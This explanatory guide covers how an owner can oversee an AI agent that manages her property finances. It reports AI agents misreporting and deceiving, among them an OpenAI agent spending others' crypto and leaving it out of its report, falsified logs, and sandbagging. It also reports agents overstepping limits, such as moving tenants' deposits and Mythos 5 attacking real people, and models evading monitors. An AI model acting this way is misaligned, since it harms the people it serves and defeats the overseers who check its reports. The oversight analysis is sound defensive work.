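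Several banks have compromised on read-only access, which lets software see balances and transactions but not move money. Citi allows it through approved data providers, and Charles Schwab is developing its own connection for AI tools. IBTimes UK points out that the technical standard behind Schwab's connection does not make it read-only, so the protection would come from the permissions Schwab sets. The investor David Sacks called read-only access "a sensible interim step" in a post that The Blaze quotes.

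Read-only access is enough for an auditor or for the software that copies balances to the dashboard, but an agent that pays plumbers and mortgages needs a separate login that the bank has approved for payments. If the agent uses the owner's password, the bank's records may not show whether she or the agent made a transfer. The agent might also be able to turn off her notices or change where her statements go. She also needs to be able to make payments herself, in case the bank blocks the agent the day before a mortgage payment is due.

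Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise money leaving an account. The owner can't approve tens of thousands of payments a quarter, but she could approve those above $25,000 and the first payment to any new recipient.

A person who uses a data service to collect records from all her banks should open and control the account with that service herself. An agent with administrator rights could disconnect one of her bank accounts, and the only sign would be a missing line in her overview. Similarly, the PCAOB forbids auditors to send confirmations through a service whose safeguards the company being audited could override.

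### One reconciliation

*Reconciliation* means comparing a report line by line with an outside record and explaining every difference. Suppose the owner reconciles one of her property companies at 30 September, using records that she got directly from its bank and its mortgage lender:

| Item | Agent's report | Outside record | Difference | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating account | $64,000 | $102,000 | +$38,000 | The agent ordered a payment to a roofer on 30 September, and the bank made it on 1 October |
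| Tenants' deposits | $90,000 | $55,000 | −$35,000 | On 12 September, $35,000 went to one of the three private companies |
| Total cash | $154,000 | $157,000 | +$3,000 | The two differences nearly cancel |
| Mortgage owing | $410,000 | $410,000 | None | The lender agrees with the report |

The first difference arose because the agent counted the payment when it gave the order and the bank counted it a day later. The owner can confirm this without relying on the agent, because the bank's October record shows 38,000 dollars going to the roofer, and the roofer's invoice is for the same amount. If the payment hadn't appeared by the middle of October, timing would no longer explain the difference.

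No later bank entry explains the second difference. The property company has lent the private company money that it will have to return to tenants, and the report omits the loan. The agent may have treated the loan as harmless because both companies are among the owner's holdings. But she may own only part of the private company, and its other creditors could have a claim on the cash. If the report also includes the 35,000 dollars in the private company's cash, it counts the same money twice.

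If she had compared only the totals, she would have seen a difference of 3,000 dollars, about 2 percent, and might have attributed it to bank charges. So she has to reconcile each account separately.

She also needs the list of transactions, because a balance shows only what an account held on a single day. If the agent had returned the 35,000 dollars on 29 September and moved it out again on 2 October, the deposit account's quarter-end balance would have matched the report. The transactions would show the money leaving and coming back. Checking one account on a day she hasn't announced would help too.

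The figures can match even when something is wrong. The lender agrees that the company owes 410,000 dollars, but the company may still have broken a condition of the mortgage. The bank can confirm that it paid the roofer, but not whether the roof still leaks.

The full set of records is a manageable 16 documents a quarter: two broker statements, seven bank statements, six mortgage statements and one list of crypto addresses. At fifteen minutes per document, she could reconcile the balances in four hours. Checking the individual payments behind those balances would take far longer, so she would have to choose a sample.

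### Where the agent's log fits

The bank's statement shows where the 35,000 dollars went, but not why. The log might show the reason, such as a loan request from a manager at the private company, and whether the agent had looked for permission. In the OpenAI wallet case, the log contained the model's reasoning about using someone else's funds, which the model left out of its report.

The log is better evidence than the agent's report because the surrounding software keeps it, but it is weaker than a bank's record because the agent works on or near the system that produces it. Auditors treat a company's internal records similarly, and trust them more when the controls over them are effective. The log also covers only the agent's side of events. It can record that the agent sent a payment order, but only the bank and the recipient know whether the money arrived. If a tenant posts a letter to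 the wrong office, the log will not include it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collects 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in such a collection, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

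Logs can be wrong in places. In a later investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the agent transcripts they evaluated from an incident at OpenAI. Those agents were working on hacking tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often an agent that manages property would do the same.

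The owner should have the software copy the log, as the agent works, to storage that the agent cannot reach. She can then compare the copy with the bank's list of transfers. If a transfer made with the agent's login is missing from the log, either someone else has used the login or the log is incomplete, and she should suspend the agent's access to that account until she knows which.

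## Checking a sample with limited time and skill

Reconciling the balances takes the owner about four hours a quarter. Suppose she can spare six more hours for the 40,000 transactions. If she needs three minutes to find a payment on the bank's list and compare it with the invoice or lease, she can check 120 transactions, or 0.3 percent.

### How many transactions to check

If a share *p* of all transactions is bad, a randomly chosen one is good with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all good with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that she meets at least one bad transaction is therefore

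1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent are bad, 299 checks give her a 95 percent chance of meeting one. That would take her fifteen hours. The table compares it with the 120 checks she has time for:

| Bad transactions among 40,000 | Chance of meeting one in 120 checks | Chance in 299 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 11% | 26% |
| 400 | 70% | 95% |
| 1,200 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

The total number of transactions hardly matters. With 4 million transactions, 299 random checks would still give her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one, as long as 1 percent were bad. But 300 checks will miss a single bad transaction among 40,000 more than 99 times in 100. Random checks can reveal a repeated error, such as paying invoices twice, but they are nearly useless against one ruinous transfer. To guard against that, she needs the bank's notices and her own approval of large payments.

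If she finds no bad transactions among the 120 she checks, she can be fairly sure that fewer than 1,000 are bad overall, because with 1,000 she would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If she finds one, the best estimate is that about 330 of the 40,000 are bad, though the true number could plausibly be from under ten to about 1,800. She should find out why it happened and check other payments of the same kind before correcting it.

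If the 1 percent rate persists, checking 120 transactions each quarter gives her a 99 percent chance of sampling at least one bad one within the year.

All of this assumes that she picks the transactions herself, with a random number generator, from lists she gets directly from her banks and brokers. If the agent supplied the list, it could accidentally leave out a payment, which then could never be picked.

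### Sampling by value

For assets, she cares more about the total value of the false entries than about their number. Suppose the agent lists 600 assets totaling 20 million dollars, and one of them, an account listed at 400,000 dollars, does not exist. If she checks 149 randomly chosen entries, she has only a 25 percent chance of picking that one.

Auditors can sample dollars rather than entries. To check an agent's list of holdings totaling 20 million dollars, an overseer numbers the dollars from 1 to 20 million by keeping a running total down the list, then draws 149 random numbers. If the first three entries are worth 50,000, 300,000 and 90,000 dollars, dollar number 200,000 falls in the second, so she checks that entry against an outside record. If 2 percent of the dollars are fictitious, her chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 95 percent. That chance is the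 same whether the 400,000 fictitious dollars are in one entry or in forty entries of 10,000 dollars each.

She also has fewer than 149 entries to check, because large entries are drawn more than once. About fifteen of the random numbers will fall on a stake listed at 2 million dollars, but she only needs to confirm it once. Smaller errors remain hard to find, since 149 draws have a 14 percent chance of hitting a fictitious 20,000 dollars.

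This method can't find an unrecorded debt, however many numbers she draws, because a loan that is missing from the list has no dollars on it to draw. An asset that the agent has listed for too little is also less likely to be drawn, because it has fewer dollars on the list than it should.

To find debts missing from the report, she has to start from outside records instead, and payments made just after the quarter ends are a good place to look. Suppose a property company pays a builder 60,000 dollars on 9 October for work finished in August. The company owed that money on 30 September, so the September report should have listed the debt. She can check every payment above 5,000 dollars in the first three weeks of October this way. Lawyers' bills are also worth reading in full, because a charge for "correspondence with the lender" may be the first sign of a dispute. This search still won't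 find a guarantee that has cost nothing so far.

### Which reports to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend studied when a check is worth its cost. In his model, a lender must pay for an inspection to see what a borrower's project has earned. Without an inspection, the borrower would report whichever result let him pay least, so he has to owe the same amount in every uninspected case. Suppose that amount is $100,000. A borrower who earned $150,000 gains nothing by claiming $120,000, because he still owes $100,000, but he would gain by claiming $60,000 if no one inspected. The lender therefore inspects only when the borrower says he can't pay in full. Townsend also showed that inspecting some of these cases at random can be better than inspecting all of them.

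The lender checks bad news because the borrower gains by understating results. An AI agent that has learned to look successful overstates them, so its owner should check its reports of success. If it reports that it failed to renew an insurance policy, she can usually believe it, and she will look into it anyway. Reports of success are far more common, and she can't check them all. Suppose the agent marks 200 jobs as complete in a quarter, but 10 of them are not. If she checks 40 at random, she has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10. She should favour jobs that can fail without an error message, such as extending a lease.

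Townsend's original rule may still apply to figures that the agent only passes on. The manager of one of her private companies might understate its profit to keep the dividend low, and the agent could report that figure in good faith. A surprisingly poor result from a company that other people run is therefore worth checking too.

### Whether the agent behaves better when it expects a check

Random checks deter people because people have something to lose. If a clerk would gain $1,000 from a false claim and lose $20,000 if caught, a 5 percent chance of a check is enough to make cheating unprofitable. An AI agent has no salary or career at stake, and the prospect of a check won't stop it from misreading a lease.

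Warning the agent that someone will check could still affect what it does, since a language model's output depends on the text it is given. Guo and colleagues found that an explicit demand for honesty made some agents much less likely to present failed work as success. A warning is a different instruction, but it might work in a similar way. It could also lead the agent to take more care only with the items it expects her to examine. She should therefore say that she will check, but draw the sample after the report arrives.

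Checks could change an agent's habits if its developer learned about the errors and trained later versions to avoid them. One owner's checks will rarely have that effect, but she can change what her agent does next by adding a correction to its standing instructions or taking away a permission. Until she has evidence that her agent responds to warnings of a check, she should value the checks for what she learns from them. She could test for such a response by announcing checks in some quarters and not in others, but a small difference, such as six errors in 100 unannounced checks and two in 100 announced ones, could easily be chance.

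### How people check agents' work

The formula also assumes that she recognises a bad transaction when she sees it. Studies of software developers, who have more practice checking agents than most people, give reason to doubt this.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One read and approved every line of code for serious work. Others looked over summaries and spot-checked whatever seemed odd, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Several judged the work by the agent's plan. That is risky, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports resemble the plan most when the agent has departed from it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and too complex to follow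 in full. But someone who checks only what seems odd will miss errors that look normal, which a random sample could catch.

In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1 percent of software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 30.8 percent reviewed changes step by step.

Attention can also fade within a single task. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention while planning, less while the agent worked, and little when evaluating the code. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did. The study covered only four people and one short task,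 so its findings need further testing. An engineer can also judge a script well without remembering how many functions it has.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first had 12 people work with an agent that browses the web. On one task, calculating what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result. On another, the agent's log recorded that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and a participant believed the log, though the cart held two.

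The researchers then designed an interface that listed each requirement of the task, marked it as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve other people judged finished tasks with both the old interface and the new one, and half of the answers they saw were wrong. They judged 72.9 percent of the answers correctly with the old interface and 77.1 percent with the new one, a difference of two answers out of 48. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 overall, and from 3.64 to 4.82 when they accepted a wrong answer.

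People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271. With so few participants, though, the overall rise in confidence could be chance, and the larger rise for wrong answers is only just more than chance would explain. The likely cause, which is still relevant to an owner with a dashboard, is that the green check marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met also got a check mark.

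### Too little time or too little understanding

A larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), shows more precisely where checking goes wrong. Its 36 participants each did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had told everyone that those tests covered only basic functions.

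Of 71 such defects with a recorded outcome, participants left 43 in place. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They checked beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it showed.

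Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. The share of hidden defects they resolved also rose with skill, from 17 percent for the six beginners to 39 percent for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57 percent for the seven advanced programmers.

Let *d* be the chance that the owner recognises a bad transaction when she checks it. The chance that she finds at least one becomes

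1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the payments are bad and she detects errors as well as the advanced programmers, 299 checks give her an 82 percent chance of finding at least one bad payment, instead of 95 percent. If she does as well as the beginners, the chance is 39 percent, and she would need about 1,800 checks, or 90 hours, to reach 95 percent. These values of *d* come from programming defects, not payments, so they are only illustrations.

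Even this is too optimistic if her problem is a lack of understanding. The formula treats each miss as independent, so someone who overlooks one bad payment may notice the next. But if she doesn't know that tenants' deposits must stay in their own account, she will approve every payment from it. If there is a one in six chance that she knows the rule, her chance of finding the problem can't exceed one in six, however many payments she checks. Sampling saves time, and a second AI that reads all 40,000 transactions could save more, but neither will help her judge something she doesn't understand.

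She can estimate *d* by having an adviser slip ten invented bad transactions into her sample. If she catches six, she has a rough estimate and can learn from the four she missed. Such feedback may help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the gain. Planted errors could also keep her alert. People caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

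She should also note how long her checks take. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign of fading attention. If she approved everything in both January and October, but her time per check fell from three minutes to forty seconds, she may have become more efficient or stopped paying attention.

### How far people follow AI advice about money

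People who can't judge a financial figure for themselves may accept the one an AI gives them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose online between two virtual index funds, one better in every respect. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers paid to persuade were less effective.

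The participants could have seen that one fund was worse, so this was over-reliance. Over-reliance is harder to identify where there is no right answer. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise the choice. Eighty-one percent revised it, and 95 percent of those moved toward the advice, though only about halfway on average. Around 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Whether the AI gave a reason made no detectable difference. The experiment took place in spring 2024, with models that are now old.

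These savers took more or less risk depending on which recommendation they happened to see. They also kept much of their original choice, which an owner can't do if she never had a view of her own.

Accounting studies have found both trust in AI and reluctance to use it. A study described by the Wisconsin School of Business measured how far managers accepted an auditor's valuation of a patent. At companies that already used AI, managers' figures were nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's when the auditor's figure came from an AI rather than a human, a difference of about 1.05 million dollars. The study measured trust, which may have been deserved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which auditors were reluctant to use an AI's advice. Outside accounting, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports on an experiment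 with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

An owner might therefore trust her agent too much or too little, and she can't tell which from how confident she feels.

### A contract the owner cannot value

Suppose the agent pays a bank $500,000 for a *structured note*, a contract whose payout depends on the prices of other assets. This one pays 9 percent interest a year for two years. At the end, the bank returns the $500,000 unless any of three named shares has fallen by more than 40 percent. If one has, the owner bears the loss on the worst of the three, which would average $250,000.

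A safe deposit would pay 4 percent, so the note earns an extra 50,000 dollars over the two years. On average, the note is worth buying if the chance of the loss is below 20 percent. Suppose each share has a 10 percent chance of falling that far. If the three always fall together, the chance of the loss is also 10 percent, and the note beats the deposit by 25,000 dollars on average. If they move independently, the chance that at least one falls that far is 27 percent, and the note does about 18,000 dollars worse than the deposit on average.

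The agent may report all the note's terms correctly. The owner can confirm with the bank that she owns the note, what she paid and that the interest has arrived, but none of this shows whether the note was a good purchase. To know that, she would have to judge how closely three share prices will move together over two years, which she can't learn by spending more time on the bank statements.

Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction in accounting. Someone can check a calculation by redoing it once the assumptions are fixed, but choosing among defensible assumptions takes judgement. They propose that an accountant record an independent estimate before seeing the AI's. They have not tested whether this improves decisions, and they warn that a mistaken first estimate can become hard to give up. An owner who has never valued such a note would be guessing at the estimate.

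Even without expertise, she can ask the bank what it would pay to buy the note back tomorrow. If the answer is 470,000 dollars, she knows that selling now would cost her 6 percent of the purchase price. She still doesn't know what the note is worth if she keeps it, because the bank's offer includes its own margin and there may be no other bidders. To find out, she needs to hire someone who values such contracts and has no stake in the sale.

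### Holding only what someone can check

The owner could instead limit the agent to holdings that she or an expert she hires can check. Listed shares, bank deposits and ordinary mortgages would qualify, as would the note if an independent expert could value it for a reasonable fee.

The rule can cost her money. Suppose the agent proposes putting 1.5 million dollars into such contracts and expects them to earn 2 percentage points a year more than simpler investments, or 30,000 dollars. The rule costs her 6,000 dollars a year if an expert can review the contracts for that fee, and the full 30,000 if no expert can. Giving up the 30,000 is worth it if she thinks the contracts have more than a 5 percent chance each year of a hidden problem that would cost her 40 percent of the money, since 40 percent is 600,000 dollars and 5 percent of that is 30,000. But the 2 points are the agent's own estimate,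 which she can't check either, so the rule could cost her less than this or even save her money.

She uses an agent partly because it can handle things that she can't, and a strict rule would lose some of that benefit. It might also force her to sell the three private companies, which are hard for anyone to value. She could allow exceptions up to a limit, such as 5 percent of the holdings. If all the exceptions became worthless, she would lose 1 million of her 20 million dollars. The limit caps her loss only if the assets can't lose more than they cost, so she should forbid guarantees and other contracts with open-ended losses unless someone has checked them.

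The rule can also fail when each holding is simple but the combination is not, for example if the agent buys shares in the company that employs most of her tenants. The expert she hires should therefore review all the holdings together at least once a year, including the ones she can check herself.

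## Asking the agent to explain what it did

In the 30 September reconciliation, the owner found that $35,000 of tenants' deposits had gone to one of her private companies on 12 September. Suppose that on 5 October she asks the agent why, and it answers: "This was a short-term liquidity measure in the interest of the holdings as a whole. The position is under review, and I expect no impact on tenants."

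That answer would fit almost any transfer, so she learns almost nothing from it. She can ask for *reasons* (why it made this transfer), an *admission* (whether it broke a rule or cut a corner) or *pointers* (which records support each statement). A reason is informative if the agent would have decided differently had the thing it names been different. An admission, or the lack of one, is informative if the agent usually admits wrongdoing. A pointer is informative if the record could contradict the agent.

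### Why a stated reason need not be the cause

When asked why it made a transfer, an agent writes a new explanation, because it has no stored reason to retrieve. The language model generates this explanation a piece at a time, basing each piece on the text it already has. If that text includes the transfer and an email about unpaid wages, the agent is likely to say that the company needed to pay wages, whether or not the email influenced the decision.

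The agent's explanation may be right, especially if the owner asks soon after the work is done. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model questioned about work it has just done can draw on its internal state from that work, including reasoning it never wrote down. Later, the software may have replaced the agent's working text with a summary, leaving the agent with little more evidence of its reasons than anyone else who reads the log. The owner should therefore have the software prompt the agent for a reason at the time of each large transfer and store the answer with the log.

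Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested faithfulness by biasing questions, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options. The bias could change the models' answers without a matching change in the reasoning, according to the summary in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). An agent could similarly choose an insurer because a salesman's email called it "the obvious choice", then give price and service as its reasons.

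Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They asked for an answer with no reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or reworded it without changing its meaning. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. The results varied between models and tasks.

Later results are mixed. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. The same review cites two other 2025 works noting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent's written calculation of a loan schedule therefore deserves more trust than its explanation of why it picked a plumber. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found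 that, on questions without planted biases, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model often keeps writing out reasoning long after it has settled on its answer.

### Changing the fact that the agent names

The owner can test a reason without seeing inside the model. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which researchers write a second version of the case, changing the factor cited as decisive in the model's reasoning, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies.

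The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something similar with Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In August 2026, agents running on that model had tried, without authorisation, to get malicious code into other people's software during a test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the follow-up. AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before, and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It also agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

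The model may have "believed" its justification, but the evidence that should have changed its conclusion did not. Its mistakes were also all in the convenient direction, since it never wrongly argued that a target was real. An owner can look for that pattern in her agent's explanations. Suppose the agent has misread ten of her rules, and each misreading permitted what it was about to do. If misreadings were equally likely to permit or forbid, the chance that all ten would permit is one in 1,024.

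Suppose the agent says it transferred the $35,000 because the private company couldn't otherwise have paid its wages. An adviser can test this by giving the original files to a copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts, then running the copy again with files that show $80,000 more in the company's bank account. If the copy makes the transfer in nine of ten runs with the original files and eight of ten with the altered ones, the wages probably mattered little. If it makes the transfer in only one of ten runs with the altered files, they probably mattered a lot. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* calls this kind of consistency between explanation and behaviour *behavioural faithfulness*, and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Behavioural faithfulness may be enough for the owner, who mainly wants to know what the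 agent will do the next time a company runs short of money.

### Less to read in the reasoning

In the OpenAI wallet case, the model's reasoning described the funds it was about to spend as "effectively abandoned", according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. An owner who read that could have objected that the funds were not abandoned.

She may find less evidence of misbehaviour in the newest models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information about its misbehaviour. Astra is also better able to control what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes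 got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the model's system card that also reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is reassuring, though less so if the flags relied partly on the model's reasoning, which now reveals less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

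Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to follow. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says experts are alarmed by looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same internal layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. An owner who relies on her agent's reasoning should therefore test that reasoning again whenever the provider changes the model.

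### Rewarding an honest confession

Developers have also tried to make admissions more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a *confession*, a second output that the model writes on request after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or judgement calls. During training, a separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

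OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess 4.4 percent of the time, on average. From OpenAI's wording, this seems to be the chance of both events happening, so it may differ from the owner's *m*, the chance that a problem goes unreported if it exists. *m* would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of the runs, and 44 percent if it did so in a tenth of them.

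Barak and colleagues argue that a model might cheat one judge but be honest with another because honesty is the easier way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests. Cheating is then more likely to earn the task reward. Denying it in the confession might also have a 50 percent chance of working. But the model can easily show how it tricked the tests, and the judge can easily check that. If the judge accepts true admissions 90 percent of the time, admitting the cheating is more likely to earn the confession reward than denying it.

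An OpenAI experiment supports this. A model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge grading them was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, so the judge approved more and more bad answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions about whether it had followed the instructions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

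Confessions work less well when the model doesn't realise that it has done something wrong. OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or unnoticed mistakes. The blogger abhishuoza, who reproduced the main results in limited form on a much smaller model, also found that honesty depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. An agent that thinks it is allowed to lend out tenants' deposits would see no reason to confess to doing so.

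A confession can also be true but leave out the worst part. When Barak and colleagues compared models before and after a newer round of training, the trained model was more likely to admit bad behaviour plainly and less likely to say it was unsure. But results seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would have blocked its release. A property agent might similarly admit paying a builder late without adding that it did so to make the quarter-end cash look better.

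The owner can't train her agent like this, but she can ask for the same three lists after each quarterly report. The list of judgement calls is the most useful for the deposits, since an agent that thought the loan was permissible might still list it as a judgement call. She should also treat "unsure" as a reason to look further. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer people's questions without raising what they didn't know to ask about.

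In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to call a reporting tool, without being asked, whenever they covertly misbehaved. They tested the agents in 15 environments that differed from the training environments, in runs that often exceeded 100 actions. For GPT-4.1, undetected successful attacks fell from 56 to 6 percent. The training covered only misbehaviour that the researchers had instructed, but the effect carried over to misbehaviour that nobody had instructed.

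Separate monitoring models of similar ability did well when an action was obviously suspicious, but did poorly when the agent hid it among normal operations. The agents' own reports worked consistently in both situations. This is promising for an owner with one bad transfer among 40,000, although both models are now old and newer ones may respond differently to the training.

### The diamond and the camera

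The argument for confessions depends on how likely a lie is to fail. Let *v* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and *t* the chance that it accepts a denial. Confessing brings more reward on average only if *v* is larger than *t*. If a fault is so subtle that the judge would miss it 99 times in 100, and the judge would understand an honest account of it 95 times in 100, denying the fault brings more reward than confessing it.

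The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the general problem in its 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, meaning getting an AI to tell people what it knows and they can't see. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner sees the vault only through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the lens. The argument runs as follows:

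1. The AI can have information about the diamond that the camera doesn't show.
2. People train it to answer questions by rewarding the answers they think are correct, and they judge by the camera.
3. The AI could learn to answer from what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe.
4. Both habits give the same answer when the camera shows the truth, so those examples can't teach the AI to prefer the first.
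5. When the camera misleads people, they reward the wrong answer, so the second habit earns more.

Training could therefore produce an AI that reports that the diamond is safe whenever the picture looks right. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 questions about property accounts, and the documents mislead the reviewers in 20 of them. An agent that reports what it knows earns 980 rewards, while one that predicts what the reviewers believe earns all 1,000. If the owner asks the second agent whether the deposits are safe, it will say yes because her dashboard shows $90,000, even if it has no wish to deceive her.

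Several objections came up in the discussion below the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues. One was that the AI doesn't know exactly how people will judge it. If their checks are varied and unpredictable, guessing what they believe becomes risky and telling the truth may be safer. Another was that training doesn't build a model's habits from nothing. If a habit of honest reporting is already strong, a few wrong rewards may not dislodge it.

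A third commenter replied that models tolerate random errors in training but learn consistent ones, and the errors here always favour what a person would believe. Models also get a huge amount of training in predicting what people would write and hardly any in reporting their own internal states. Someone else pointed out that the 2021 report's goal was a solution that works even in the worst case, so a method that falls short of that can still help with ordinary models.

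The word-count experiment is some evidence against the pessimistic view. If the model had only predicted the weak judge's beliefs, its confessions should have become less accurate too, but they became more accurate. However, it is much easier to demonstrate that a sentence has the wrong number of words than that a stake in a private company is worth 1.4 million dollars and not 2.0 million.

Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, made progress on a harder case, where the questioner doesn't know what the model is hiding. They trained models to admit simple factual errors, then questioned them about hidden objectives. The trained models' answers scored 0.98 out of 1 for identifying the objectives, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A model without this training lied and scored 0. The trained models also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details. Because the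 researchers had to know the hidden objectives to score the answers, the result can't show how models behave when nobody knows the truth.

The owner is better off than the person watching the vault because she can also check the bank's own record. The argument matters most to her for things that no outside record would settle, such as an unlisted guarantee or a disputed valuation.

### From an answer to claims that can fail

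In September 2026, Business Insider reported on a personal AI agent that gave a false account of how it had logged in and corrected it when pressed. Pressing helped in this case, but a revised account can also be false. An agent that seeks approval might abandon a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful.

Suppose one in ten of an agent's first answers is false, and that under pressure it changes 80 percent of its false answers and 10 percent of its true ones. Of 100 answers, it would change eight false ones and nine true ones. Only 47 percent of the changed answers would have been false to begin with, compared with about 2 percent of the answers it kept. The owner can estimate these rates by sometimes pressing the agent on matters she has already checked. For a login, she can ask which account the agent used and when, then compare the reply with the website's record.

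She can do the same with the vague answer about the $35,000. She asks the agent to replace it with separate claims, to give a dated record for each, and to state what would prove the claim wrong:

| Claim | Record and date | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without the transfer, the company couldn't have paid wages of $48,000 on 15 September | The company's statement, directly from its bank, for 11 to 15 September | It already had $48,000 before the transfer |
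| A customer owes the company $60,000 and will pay by 20 October | The customer's reply to the owner, then the bank's list for October | The customer disputes the bill, or no payment arrives |
| The company will return the $35,000 by 31 October | The deposit account's bank statement for 31 October | The money isn't back |
| No tenant is due a refund before then | The leases, and tenants' own answers about notice, as of 5 October | A tenant is leaving in October |
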